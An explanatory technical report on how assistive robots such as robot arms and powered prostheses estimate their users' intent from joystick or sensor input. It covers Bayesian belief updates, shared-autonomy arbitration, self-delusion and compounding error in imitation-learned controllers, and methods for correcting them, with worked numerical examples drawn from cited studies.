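# How far assistive robots can be trusted to act on learned models of what their users want

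## How a device estimates what its user wants and acts on the estimate

Assistive robots help people with limited movement do everyday tasks. They include wheelchair-mounted robot arms, powered prosthetic legs, and exoskeletons, which are wearable motorised frames. Users control them with joysticks, tubes they sip and puff on, or electrical signals from their muscles. These inputs carry far less detail than moving a whole arm or leg requires, so many devices run software that estimates what the user is trying to do and supplies part of the movement.

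In an example from *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a person uses a joystick to steer a robot arm across a table on which a cup and a box of tissues stand close together. The first few commands reveal little about which object the person wants, because the shortest path to the tissues may also be a good path to the cup. The commands are also noisy, since a hand can tremble, overshoot or correct itself. A typical joystick has two axes and the arm may have seven joints, so the user has to switch between modes, as *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (Losey, Jeon and colleagues, 2021) describes. One mode moves the gripper across the table and another controls its height and rotation. A push that seems to lead away from the cup may therefore just be a step in lining up the gripper.

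People also find it hard to infer a user's goal from a robot's movements. In *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics* (Jain and Argall, 2018), twelve people watched a robot arm replay 30 movements that an expert had steered, in scenes with two to four objects, and named the object it was heading for. They were right more often than wrong, but were unsure much of the time. The best algorithm tested was right more of the time than they were, which Jain and Argall attribute to people's readiness to answer "not sure".

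The user's *intent* is what the user is trying to bring about, such as grasping the cup. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis, 2025) uses the word for anything from the exact path a person wants a hand to follow to plans and preferences. An *intent model* estimates the intent from commands, body signals, movement or images. It usually outputs a *belief*, which is the set of probabilities it currently assigns to a list of possible intents, such as 0.7 for the cup and 0.3 for the tissues. A *policy* is a rule that turns what a device has observed into its next action. In *shared autonomy*, the user's input and the device's own decisions together determine the movement, and *arbitration* is the rule that decides how much weight each receives.

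### Updating the belief

A belief has to change with every command. Jain and Argall handle this with a hidden Markov model, which is a simple kind of *sequence model*: a model of how observations and actions follow one another in time. (The transformers behind chatbots are another kind.) The intent is "hidden" because no sensor measures it, and the model is "Markov" because it takes the next intent to depend only on the present one. When the user gives command $u$, the belief in each intent $g'$ becomes

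$$b'(g') \propto P(u \mid g') \sum_{g} P(g' \mid g)\, b(g)$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $b(g)$ is the belief in intent $g$ before the command. $P(g' \mid g)$ is the probability that a user who had intent $g$ a moment ago now has intent $g'$, which allows for changes of mind. The sum over all earlier intents gives the belief in $g'$ just before the program takes the new command into account. $P(u \mid g')$, the likelihood, is the probability that a user who wanted $g'$ would give the command $u$. The sign $\propto$ means that the products still need scaling, so the program computes one for every intent and divides each by their total to make the new beliefs add up to one.

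Suppose the user wants either the cup or the tissues, each with a starting probability of 0.5, and for now never changes intent. Each command has a likelihood of 0.6 if the user wants the cup and 0.3 if the user wants the tissues. After one command, multiplying each starting probability by its likelihood gives 0.30 and 0.15, so the belief in the cup is 0.30/0.45, or 0.67. A second such command raises it to 0.80 and a third to 0.89. Each command doubles the odds in favor of the cup, from 1:1 to 2:1, then 4:1, then 8:1.

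The transition term changes the estimate more than one might expect. Jain and Argall set the probability that the user changes goal to 0.1 at each step, and the right-hand column below repeats the calculation with that figure. In the last row, the user has changed course, so the likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.3 swap.

| Commands so far | Belief in the cup, intent fixed | Belief in the cup, 0.1 chance of change per step |
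|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 towards the cup | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 towards the cup | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 3 towards the cup | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 10 towards the cup | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| 10 towards the cup, then 2 towards the tissues | 0.996 | 0.49 |

If the model assumed a fixed intent, the user would need ten contrary commands to bring the belief back to even. If it allows for the intent to change, two are enough to make the tissues the more likely goal. Allowing for change also keeps the belief in the cup from rising much above 0.90, however many commands point to it. Jain and Argall's experiment with novice users supports allowing for change. When users switched goals in mid-reach, a comparison method that scored the whole path so far against each object kept giving high probabilities to the wrong one, and the hidden Markov version did significantly better.

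Designers can also use finer hidden states than "cup" and "tissues". In *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, Brooks and Szafir (2020) treat each possible grasp of an object as a separate state and add up the grasps' probabilities to get the object's probability. They set the chance of switching grasps at one per cent per step and the chance of switching objects at zero, in an experiment where they told each participant which object to pick up.

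The update multiplies likelihoods, which is valid only if the commands are independent of one another once the intent is fixed. Joystick readings hardly ever are. A user who holds the stick to the left for a second produces a run of nearly identical readings, and the formula counts each one as fresh evidence. At ten readings a second, the belief in the example would reach 0.89 in three-tenths of a second, from a single push. To compensate, Jain and Argall average the commands over two seconds. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, average over one second and also cap beliefs at 0.95 so that the robot does not become overconfident in a single goal.

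### Where the likelihoods come from

The 0.6 and 0.3 in the example were simply assumptions. A real device needs a model of how people steer, and the common choice is the noisy-rational model, also known as the Boltzmann model:

$$P(u \mid g) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(u)\big)$$

Here $Q_g(u)$ is the value of command $u$ to someone with goal $g$. Brooks and Szafir define it as the distance by which the command would bring the gripper closer to the grasp. Liu and colleagues subtract a penalty for effort. Jain and Argall, and Fu and colleagues, score how closely the command's direction matches the direction an automatic controller would take. Under each definition, the model assigns the highest probability to good commands and a small probability to bad ones.

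The number $\beta$ measures how consistently the user chooses the more valuable command. Suppose one of two possible commands is worth one unit more than the other. The model gives the better command a probability of 50 per cent at $\beta = 0$, 73 per cent at $\beta = 1$ and 95 per cent at $\beta = 3$. Suppose also that the two values are swapped if the user wants the other object, and that the device starts with equal probabilities for the two objects. After one command, these percentages are also the probabilities that the user wants the object it favours, so a higher $\beta$ makes the device's belief change faster.

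Jain and Argall call $\beta$ a "rationality index", which is slightly misleading because a clumsy interface, an obstacle on the table or a tremor will lower it even in a user whose reasoning is sound. Its size also depends on the units of $Q$, so values from different systems can't be compared directly. Jain and Argall fitted a value of 0.045 to pilot data, while Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) report in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* that earlier systems typically set it to 1.

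Setting $\beta$ too high is more dangerous than setting it too low. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), which studies the closely related task of learning what a person values from their feedback, proves that a robot's confidence rises with the $\beta$ it assumes. A high value then leads to poor inferences about a person who makes mistakes, while a low value remains a good choice even for someone who makes none. Designers seem to set $\beta$ too high, since *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) reports that simple algorithms often overestimate how rational people are. It proposes letting $\beta$ vary with the situation, which makes sense for a joystick user who steers well across open table and badly in the last few centimetres.

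The formula itself has another weakness. *LESS is More* (2020) points out that the Boltzmann model treats behaviour as a choice from a set of options, so the probability of any one movement depends heavily on the other options in the set. If a programmer lists twenty nearly identical paths around the left of the cup and one around the right, the model will predict that users will go left simply because more of the listed paths go that way.

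### Three routes from estimate to movement

A device that has estimated what its user wants still needs a rule for acting on the estimate. *GUIDER* (2026) observes that most shared-autonomy systems build the estimate directly into this rule, and argues for keeping the two separate because working out what a user wants is a different job from deciding how to intervene. Devices in this field turn estimates into action in three main ways.

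Powered prostheses and exoskeletons often rely on a classifier that assigns the latest sensor readings to one of a few categories, each with its own predefined controller. For a powered leg, the categories are activities such as level walking and stair climbing. Cardona and colleagues describe a walking recogniser with three classes (continue, turn and stop), and *Intention Reasoning for User Action Sequences* cites a hip exoskeleton that recognises movement with an LSTM, a neural network that retains information from earlier readings. The device runs the selected controller in full, so a powered leg would run the whole stair controller even if the classifier gave stairs a probability of only 0.6.

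Robot arms more often pass the belief to a planner, which uses it to compute a movement, and planners handle uncertainty differently. Brooks and Szafir's controller moves the arm towards an object once the belief in it passes 0.5, while Fu and colleagues' system waits until it exceeds 0.8. In the cup example, Brooks and Szafir's arm would start to help after the first command, and Fu and colleagues' after the third. Losey and colleagues' system has no threshold and aims for the average position of all the objects, weighted by belief. An even belief sends the arm towards the midpoint between cup and tissues, and a belief of 0.80 in the cup sends it towards a point four-fifths of the way from the tissues to the cup. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that forms a belief from the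 operator's gaze and the arm's motion, and uses the belief's entropy to set how much the robot does on its own. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. For two objects, it is one bit when the split is even, about half a bit when the belief in one is 0.89, and zero when the belief is certain.

The remaining route does not depend on an explicit estimate. Engineers collect *demonstrations*, recordings of a person performing or steering the task, and train a model to output the action itself. Losey and colleagues did this for eating with a robot arm. The recordings could come from a caregiver guiding the arm by hand or from the user working slowly through the ordinary joystick modes. A neural network trained on pairs of situation and arm movement learned to turn the joystick's two numbers into motion of all seven joints. The same push to the right could move the arm towards a piece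 of tofu from one side, or start a cutting motion once the fork was above it. Losey and colleagues also combined this route with the belief-weighted assistance described above, by giving the network a belief over the food items and blending its output with that assistance.

A system of this last kind can misbehave even when it has been told the goal. Fu and colleagues compared their own method with SAPS, which blends joystick commands with the actions of a large model pretrained on robot recordings. Participants told SAPS aloud what they wanted, but users still complained that it "often resisted their inputs", and eight of the twelve ranked it last of four methods. The sample was small and made up of mostly young people from one campus, and they might have preferred a different pretrained model. Still, their complaint was about how the system moved, so guessing the goal better would not have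 fixed it.

### Two kinds of error, and two senses of trust

A *misrecognition* occurs when the model picks the wrong intent from its list, as when the user wants the cup but the arm moves toward the tissues. The user can correct this with further commands, as the last row of the table shows. An *unmodelled state* is an intent, or a condition of the user or the world, that the model cannot represent. For example, the user may want to push the tissue box aside, or may be too tired to hold the stick steady, or the cup may be glued to the table.

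The same calculation can make the device confident that the user wants the cup when the user wants neither object. Suppose each command fits both listed intents badly, with a likelihood of 0.02 for the cup and 0.01 for the tissues. The ratio is still two to one. Scaling the products to add up to one removes the information that both are tiny, so the belief in the cup rises through 0.67, 0.80 and 0.89 as before. Zurek and colleagues found this effect on a simulated arm. More commands increase the false confidence. A longer list of intents helps, and newer systems use large language or vision models to propose goals that no programmer wrote down. However, *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) reports that the top-ranked guess of such vision models often flips back and forth over time.

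We can't tell from either kind of error whether people will use the device. *Trust* is the user's willingness to rely on it, and *trustworthiness* is whether it deserves that reliance. Brooks and Szafir recorded the share of each successful grasp during which the user left the controls alone. That is a reasonable measure of trust, but a high share could come from a good controller or from an inattentive user. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) shows that trust can change without any change in the controller's accuracy. The experimenters kept the controller the same, changed only how the robot presented its estimate of the user's goal, and found that trust depended on whether the information suited the task. A good display may still make the system safer if it lets the user catch a mistake sooner. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning,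 Learning, and Control Applications*, warn that systems can also erode trust if they are opaque or often override the user without clear justification.

### Four questions for every case

One can judge whether to rely on a particular device by asking how often its estimate is right, whether its confidence is calibrated, what it does when it is wrong, and whether the user can correct it in time. These questions are this report's own framework, not an established standard in robotics.

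How often an estimate is right depends on what counts as right. Jain and Argall measured the share of time during which the correct object led the runner-up by more than 30 percentage points. On the recorded movements, a crude method that favours the nearest object was right least often, but it was also wrong least often, because it stayed uncertain until the arm had almost arrived. The method that scores the whole path was both right and wrong more often. Ranking by accuracy alone would put the nearest-object method last, though it might well deserve a higher rank for a user whom wrong help could injure.

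*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. One could check it by collecting all the moments when the belief in some object was near 0.89 and seeing whether the user wanted that object about 89% of the time. Jain and Argall report a related measure, log-loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true intent. A belief of 0.89 in the cup gives a log-loss of 0.12 if the user wants the cup and 2.2 if the user wants the tissues, so confident mistakes worsen the score sharply. However, log-loss mixes accuracy with calibration, so a good score does not establish that the user wants the object about 80% of the time when the belief is at a threshold of 0.8. Cardona and colleagues list calibrated uncertainty among the outputs that an intent estimator must pass to the controller, and a planner with a fixed threshold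 seems to need it.

Jain and Argall warn that assistance towards the wrong goal could be worse than none. An uncertain device has milder options, such as holding off or helping only weakly. Fu and colleagues' arm returns full control to a user whose commands point away from the suggested action for every goal on the list. The wearer of a prosthetic leg has no equivalent of letting go of a joystick, because they may already be standing on the leg.

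To correct an error in time, the user must notice it and have enough control to overrule the device. Liu and colleagues argue that noticing is often the hard part, because when two objects lie in nearly the same direction, the user cannot see that the arm has chosen the wrong one until it has moved well off course. The amount of control users have varies widely between designs. At the strongest setting in Brooks and Szafir's study, the user's command had a weight of one per cent in the final movement, while Fu and colleagues gave the robot's contribution a weight of only ten per cent so that the user could always override it. Losey and colleagues rewarded their network during training for keeping every goal within reach of the joystick in every situation, in case the user changed their mind. The time available for correction depends on the body part. A reach for a cup takes seconds, and the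 user can watch all of it, but when a robotic leg begins a stair step on level ground, its wearer has less than a stride to correct it.

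## A sequence model trained on demonstrations and run as a controller

A powered leg can start a stair step on level ground even when its model fits the training recordings as well as any model could. Engineers train the model to predict what a demonstrator will do next, and the device carries out the prediction. The device's own actions then become part of the history the model uses to predict, and the model treats them as if a demonstrator had chosen them.

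### From recordings to movement

A recording of a task alternates between observations $o$, such as camera images or joint angles, and the demonstrator's actions $a$. A sequence model estimates

$$P(a_{t+1} \mid a_{1:t},\, o_{1:t})$$

which is the probability of each possible next action, given all the actions and observations so far. Someone who only wants a forecast can stop there. To turn the forecast into a policy, the program draws an action from these probabilities, sends it to the motors, adds it to the history and repeats the calculation. The simplest version, *behaviour cloning*, uses ordinary supervised learning, with each recorded situation as an input and the demonstrator's action as the correct answer.

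Kumra and Sahin (2018), in *Collaborative Robot Learning from Demonstrations using Hidden Markov Model State Distribution*, built a small system that learns from demonstrations on Baxter, a research robot with two seven-jointed arms. A teacher holds the arm and moves it through a task three times while the robot records its joint angles 1,000 times a second. One pass through the cup-stacking task produces 18,000 to 20,000 readings. The program converts these into gripper positions and orientations and keeps only about twenty "key-points", mostly places where the path bends sharply. Fourteen hand-tuned thresholds determine which points it keeps. Keeping too few key-points loses parts of the task, while keeping too many makes the model copy the quirks of single demonstrations.

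A clustering algorithm then groups nearby key-points from all three demonstrations, and the program replaces each key-point with the label of its group. Cup stacking needed 19 groups. Each demonstration is now a short string of symbols, which a hidden Markov model can handle. The hidden states in this model are stages of the task, whereas in Jain and Argall's model they were the user's goals. The model runs "left to right", so from any stage it can only stay, move on to the next stage or skip one. If a demonstration spends ten time steps in a stage, the program starts with estimated probabilities of 0.88 for staying, 0.10 for moving on and 0.02 for skipping.

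The Baum-Welch algorithm improves these guesses by using the current probabilities to estimate which stage produced each symbol, recomputing the probabilities from those estimates, and repeating both steps until the fit stops improving. The Viterbi algorithm then finds the most probable sequence of stages. At each step it keeps only the best path to each stage, and at the end it traces the most probable path backward. The program aligns the timing of the demonstrations, draws a smooth curve through the chosen stages, and converts the curve into joint angles.

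Baxter reproduced the cup-stacking task and a second one, in which it moved a wooden block and put it back. Kumra and Sahin give no success rate over repeated attempts, so the result shows that the method can work but not how reliably. The robot also computes its whole path before it moves and does not detect where the objects are. If someone shifted the stack of cups by ten centimetres, the robot would release the cup where the stack used to be. Kumra and Sahin leave learning the objects' positions to future work.

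The arm avoids one mistake because it never revises an estimate in mid-movement. A leg that has to respond to the ground must keep predicting as it walks, using a history that includes its own steps.

### Self-delusion

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) use a game in *Shaking the foundations* to show what can go wrong. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. The demonstrator knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. The recordings show which box the demonstrator opened and what was inside, but not what the demonstrator knew. A model trained on them predicts very well. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once the demonstrator has opened box 1, it correctly predicts a prize.

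When the model plays, it still gives each box a probability of one half, so it picks at random, say box 1. The history now contains the entry "opened box 1". In every recording that entry came before a prize, so the model predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. This is *self-delusion*, in which a model treats its own action as evidence about a hidden fact. The demonstrator's choice was evidence because the demonstrator knew where the prize was, but the model chose at random.

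Statisticians distinguish *conditioning* on an event (learning that it happened) from *intervening* (making it happen). *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a farmer who wants to know how slippery the pavement gets when the sprinkler runs for ten minutes. If she looks up days when it happened to run that long, she mostly gets days from certain seasons, with those seasons' rainfall. If she turns the sprinkler on herself, she can't infer anything about the season from the fact that it ran. The notation for an intervention is $do(\cdot)$.

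For a hidden fact $\theta$, an action $a$ and a later observation $o$, the two beliefs are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The only difference is the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that a demonstrator who knew $\theta$ would have taken action $a$. In the belief update for the cup and the tissues, it was right to include this factor for the user's command, because the user knows what they want. A device that acts without knowing $\theta$ has to leave the factor out for its own actions. It can still learn from their results, since opening box 1 and finding a frog determines $\theta$. Ortega and colleagues mention a parallel in the brain, where the motor system sends a copy of each command to the sensory system, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.

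The powered leg shows how quickly the error builds up. Suppose the leg cannot sense whether stairs are ahead and starts at even odds. Its demonstrators could see the ground, and lifted the foot high with probability 0.9 at stairs and 0.1 on the level. The model's first lift is therefore equally likely to be high or low. If it happens to be high and the model counts it as evidence, the belief in stairs becomes

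$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

| High lifts so far | Belief in stairs, lifts counted as evidence | Probability that the next lift is high | Belief in stairs, lifts treated as interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

After two high lifts, the model assigns a 99 per cent probability to stairs, although it has received no information about the ground. Each high lift also makes another more likely. Over many walks, about half would settle into a stair gait and half into a level gait, whatever the ground was like.

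Treating the lifts as interventions removes the false confidence but gives the leg no information about the surface ahead. Its estimate stays at 0.5, so if it kept sampling from its demonstrators' behaviour, it would lift high on about half its steps, which no wearer would accept. The 0.5 estimate is useful only if the designer has given the leg a sensible way to act under uncertainty, such as a gait that is safe on both surfaces.

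Poor results do not always correct the delusion either. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, one of which pays out three times in four and the others one time in four. The demonstrator knows the best arm and pulls it 60 per cent of the time, and pulls each of the others 10 per cent of the time. They show three runs of twenty pulls for each of two ways of updating the model. When the model counted its own pulls as evidence, two of the three runs settled on a wrong arm. When it learned only from the payouts, all three ended up pulling the best arm almost every time. Three runs are too few to measure how often the model goes wrong, but the odds show how it can. Counting a pull of a wrong arm as evidence multiplies that arm's odds against the best arm by 0.6/0.1, or 6. A failure to pay divides those odds by only 3, so they double even when the wrong arm pays nothing.

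### When good sensors make the problem negligible

Ortega and colleagues limit their argument by saying that self-delusion has a negligible effect when observations provide enough information about the hidden fact. The leg example can show how much information is enough. Suppose the leg is on level ground and has just made one high lift, and a sensor then correctly reports level ground.

| Reliability of the sensor | Belief in stairs, lift counted as evidence | Belief in stairs, lift treated as an intervention |
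|---|---|---|
| No sensor | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Right 60% of the time | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Right 80% of the time | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Right 99% of the time | 0.08 | 0.01 |

With the best sensor, both calculations lead to the same gait. With a sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time, the deluded leg still favours stairs, while the other favours level ground. Self-delusion is therefore mainly a danger for devices whose demonstrators knew much more than the sensors can detect. The demonstrator might have known what ground lay ahead or, for an assistive arm, the reason for reaching.

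Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) reach the same conclusion by a different argument in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*. They expect the largest delusions when the demonstrator's behaviour is very regular and the surroundings are noisy, because the actions then look like the most reliable evidence available. Skilled demonstrators on uneven ground would fit that description fairly well.

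### Attempts to repair it

Ortega and colleagues' remedy needs a teacher during training. The model acts, the teacher reveals what they would have done at that point, and the model is penalised more heavily the less probability it gave to the teacher's action. The model's own action stays in the history, so over many tasks the model learns how little it can infer about the task from that action. Recordings alone are generally not enough, because when the model's action differs from the recorded one, the recording can't show what would have happened next.

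Vuorio and colleagues looked for a method that does not need the teacher. Their program first explores the environment with a policy that has no access to the hidden fact, and learns to infer that fact from how the environment responds. Because the policy lacks this access, the program cannot learn from that policy's actions to treat actions as clues. The program then infers the hidden fact in the stored demonstrations and trains a new policy that takes the inferred fact as an input.

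Vuorio and colleagues tested this on the five-armed slot machine and on three simulated control tasks: a lunar lander whose left and right engine controls might be swapped, a running robot with a hidden target speed, and a four-legged robot with a hidden destination. In each case the demonstrator knew the hidden fact, while the learner had only noisy evidence about it. Plain behaviour cloning did much worse than a learner that was told the fact. Querying the demonstrator during training fixed the problem in all three control tasks. Their method matched that performance on the lander and the running robot and came close on the four-legged robot. GAIL, an established method that trains a learner to behave indistinguishably from the demonstrator, beat plain cloning only on the lander.

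These results confirm that the effect is large enough to matter outside a toy game, but they came from simulations with unlimited demonstrations. The method also assumes that the hidden fact stays the same for the whole episode, whereas someone walking may encounter stairs, a ramp and a level corridor within a minute. Finally, it has to explore, which can cause falls that are harmless in simulation but could injure someone wearing a prosthetic leg.

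Retraining a model on the results of its own actions is another option. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, using a padlock made of 15 switches. In the training games, the correct settings for ten switches were always the same, the other five changed each game, and the players knew all 15. A small transformer trained on these games predicted that its own attempts would succeed, because the players' attempts always had. Retraining it on its own games, with failures labelled as failures, cut the researchers' measure of delusion from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. The model forecast its own success much more accurately, but it still had no access to the five settings that changed.

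Douglas and colleagues also describe a related fault, which they call *predictor-policy incoherence*. In a game where a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times, choosing diamonds every time always wins. Starting with hearts wins half the time whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. If a model learns from players who choose at random and then makes its first choice the way winners do, it will choose hearts two times in three. Starting with diamonds looks bad because most of the recorded players who did so later chose hearts and lost, although the model itself would have kept choosing diamonds. Similarly, a robot arm trained on demonstrators of mixed skill might avoid regrasping a cup by the handle if most of the demonstrators who tried it fumbled the next move.

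Douglas and colleagues prove that, in the finite games they analyse, repeatedly retraining a model on its own successful runs leads towards the best possible policy. They suggest that this result may also help to explain why such retraining improves language-model agents. Retraining a prosthetic leg's controller this way, though, would require some runs in which the user stumbles.

### Small mistakes that grow

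A cloned policy can also fail even when nothing is hidden from it. Demonstrations by a skilled person mostly show situations that skilled people get into. If the robot drifts a little, it enters a situation with few examples, predicts worse, and drifts further. Researchers call this compounding error.

Suppose a policy errs with probability 0.001 at each step and never recovers from its first error. On average, it will spend about 5 steps off course in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task. Doubling the task's length nearly quadruples the time off course because a longer task has more chances for an error and more steps left after it. If the policy could get back on course within one step, the averages would be only about 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

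Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, restate the classic bound, which goes back to work by Ross and Bagnell in 2010:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim R\,H\,L(\hat\pi)$$

The left side is the expected reward that the learned policy $\hat\pi$ loses compared with the demonstrator $\pi^*$. $H$ is the number of steps, $R$ is the largest possible total reward, and $L(\hat\pi)$ is the policy's average error rate in situations that the demonstrator visits. The sign $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". If each step can yield up to one unit of reward, $R$ equals $H$ and the loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

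DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, aims to slow this growth by letting the robot make mistakes during training. The robot runs its current policy, an expert labels each situation it reaches with the correct action, and the program adds these examples to the training data and refits the policy. This gives the robot examples of how to recover from its own errors. In the bound, $\mu$ replaces $R$, where $\mu$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If $\mu$ is a small constant, the loss grows only in proportion to the task's length.

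That condition matters for assistive devices. An arm that reaches a few centimetres to the wrong side of a cup can move back, so $\mu$ is small. If one wrong action makes the wearer of a robotic leg fall, even an expert who took over immediately afterwards could not undo it, and the bound offers no improvement. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without extra assumptions no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert as it learns.

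Recent results are more favourable in some settings and much worse in others. Foster and colleagues analysed cloning with log-loss, the measure Jain and Argall used for intent estimates. They assume that one set of parameters governs the policy at every step, that the policy can represent the demonstrator exactly, and that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. Under these assumptions, the error of plain cloning grows linearly with the length of the task, and questioning the expert cannot improve on this without further assumptions. Human demonstrators vary, however, and Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can then return unless mistakes are recoverable in a suitable sense. They also expect interactive training to help in practice, in ways that current theory is too coarse to capture.

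*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) covers actions that are quantities, such as a motor's speed or force, rather than choices from a list. It proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look harmless, if the learned policy is of a simple type. An error of one millimetre that grew by 10 per cent at each step would reach about 12 centimetres after 50 steps. The result holds for any learning algorithm that never interacts with the system, so a better way of fitting the same recordings does not help. If the system itself is unstable, no policy learned purely from recordings avoids this growth. Walking on a powered leg is probably closer to the unstable case than reaching slowly across a table is.

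These findings don't flatly contradict one another. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains that guarantees like Foster and colleagues' require the learner to match the demonstrator in a sense that is not feasible when actions are continuous. Foster and colleagues, however, found that task length made no difference on a simulated walking robot with continuous actions. A worst-case proof allows for such benign examples, but a designer cannot tell from it whether a particular arm or leg is one of them.

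*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* also identifies remedies that do not need an expert to correct the policy as it runs. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better than simple cloning in its simulations. *Action chunking*, in which the policy commits to several actions before its next observation, helped further. Demonstrations that deliberately spread out around the ideal path also help. In an assistive device, however, a user who changes their mind may have to wait for the chunk to end.

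### Correcting the robot without taking it over

Labelling actions for a robot that someone else is steering is awkward for people. A common variant, HG-DAgger, lets a person watch the robot and take full control when it goes wrong. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, changed what happens during such a correction. In their system the robot keeps contributing, and the executed action is

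$$(1 - \alpha)\,a_{\text{human}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{policy}}$$

The robot's weight $\alpha$ in the blend falls when the person's command points in a different direction from the policy's, when the scene looks unlike the training data, or when the person pushes hard. This blending comes from shared control for assistive arms, but here it is used to produce training data for a robot that will later work alone.

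The system computes $\alpha$ separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation. With full agreement and full confidence, the policy's target weight is 0.78 when the person pushes at 30 per cent of the maximum, 0.25 at 50 per cent and almost zero at full strength. The person can therefore always regain control by pushing harder, and the system smooths changes in the weight over successive steps.

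Smith and colleagues started from a diffusion policy that predicts 16 actions and executes 8 of them before taking a new observation. They trained it on about 50 demonstrations per task, then ran five rounds of corrections with each method. Two of the researchers supplied the corrections.

| Task | Success after corrections with full takeover (HG-DAgger) | Success after blended corrections (BlenDAgger) |
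|---|---|---|
| Scooping almonds (real robot) | 15% | 50% |
| Stowing a can in a cupboard (real robot) | 40% | 70% |
| Preparing coffee (simulated) | 19% | 27% |
| Thawing food in a microwave (simulated) | 5% | 12% |
| Picking and placing an object (simulated) | about 90% | about 90% |

The real-robot figures come from only 20 attempts each, so chance could account for some of blending's lead on the cupboard task, where it had 14 successes against 8. But blending was ahead in every round on both real tasks, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the results. With blending, the robot's movements changed 57 per cent less abruptly when a correction began or ended, and the corrected paths stayed closer to the training data. Both should help, because errors compound.

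The details of the arbitration mattered less than one might expect. On the coffee task, after three rounds, a fixed half-and-half blend had a 15 per cent success rate, compared with 27 per cent for the full method and 5 per cent for full takeover. But with the fixed blend, the robot's movement took a median of 1.15 seconds to roughly match the person's command, compared with 0.20 seconds with the full method. The adaptive rule seems useful mainly because it lets the person overrule the robot quickly.

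Fourteen novices then tried both methods on the real tasks. With blending, they finished sooner and spent less time correcting, but they reported no clear difference in workload and did not find the robot smoother. Policies trained on their blended corrections did better than those trained on their full takeovers in three of four comparisons. The gains were smaller than with the researchers' corrections, and on the almond task, training on the novices' full takeovers reduced the policy's successes to zero. A home device that learns from its owner's corrections could also get worse.

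BlenDAgger also trains the policy on actions that the policy partly produced. Ortega and colleagues warn that a model retrained on its own output will confirm its own biases. But in this experiment the blended targets worked slightly better than the human part alone, at 27 per cent against 23 after three rounds. One likely reason is that the cameras showed the policy most of what the person could see, so there was little hidden information for it to infer wrongly. A task that depended on the person's private wishes would be a harder test.

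### Users who adapt to the device

Someone using an assistive arm reacts to what the arm does, unlike a demonstrator who works alone. The discussion so far has treated the person's input as independent of the device, and most intent models are likewise built on the assumption that people steer the same way with or without assistance.

Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, tested that assumption with a computer game and a robot arm. In the game, 24 people used arrow keys to steer a fast-moving ball into bubbles. They played once with direct control, once with their input and the assistance weighted equally, and once with the assistance in full control of the ball. In the last condition, the assistance used their key presses only as evidence of which bubble they wanted. With equal weights, many players stopped aiming at single bubbles and steered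 towards clusters, leaving the fine steering to the assistance. With the assistance in full control, 18 described following the robot's lead and 10 pressed keys more or less at random. The recorded key presses were consistent with these accounts, since players changed direction less the more control the assistance had.

In the arm experiment, thirty passers-by tried to pick up one of two cups while the system's "assistance" steered towards three points where there was no cup. When their input and the system's had equal weight, they succeeded in 42 of 120 first attempts. Aronson and Short take success as proof that users adapted, which is a little too strong, since someone who simply kept pushing towards the cup whenever the arm drifted might also succeed. The five best performers provide better evidence. They still succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts in a harder setting, where their input had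 a weight of only 0.2 and pushing could hardly have overpowered the system. Some participants described finding positions where the arm would stay put by itself. The tasks were simple and most participants were students, so adaptation may look different in someone who uses an arm every day.

If users respond to the assistance, part of their input is an effect of the device's own earlier actions. Treating all of that input as evidence about the user's goal, as an intent model might, would then be a milder form of the self-delusion mistake that Ortega and colleagues describe. The link between this study and theirs is an inference, which neither study proposed or measured.

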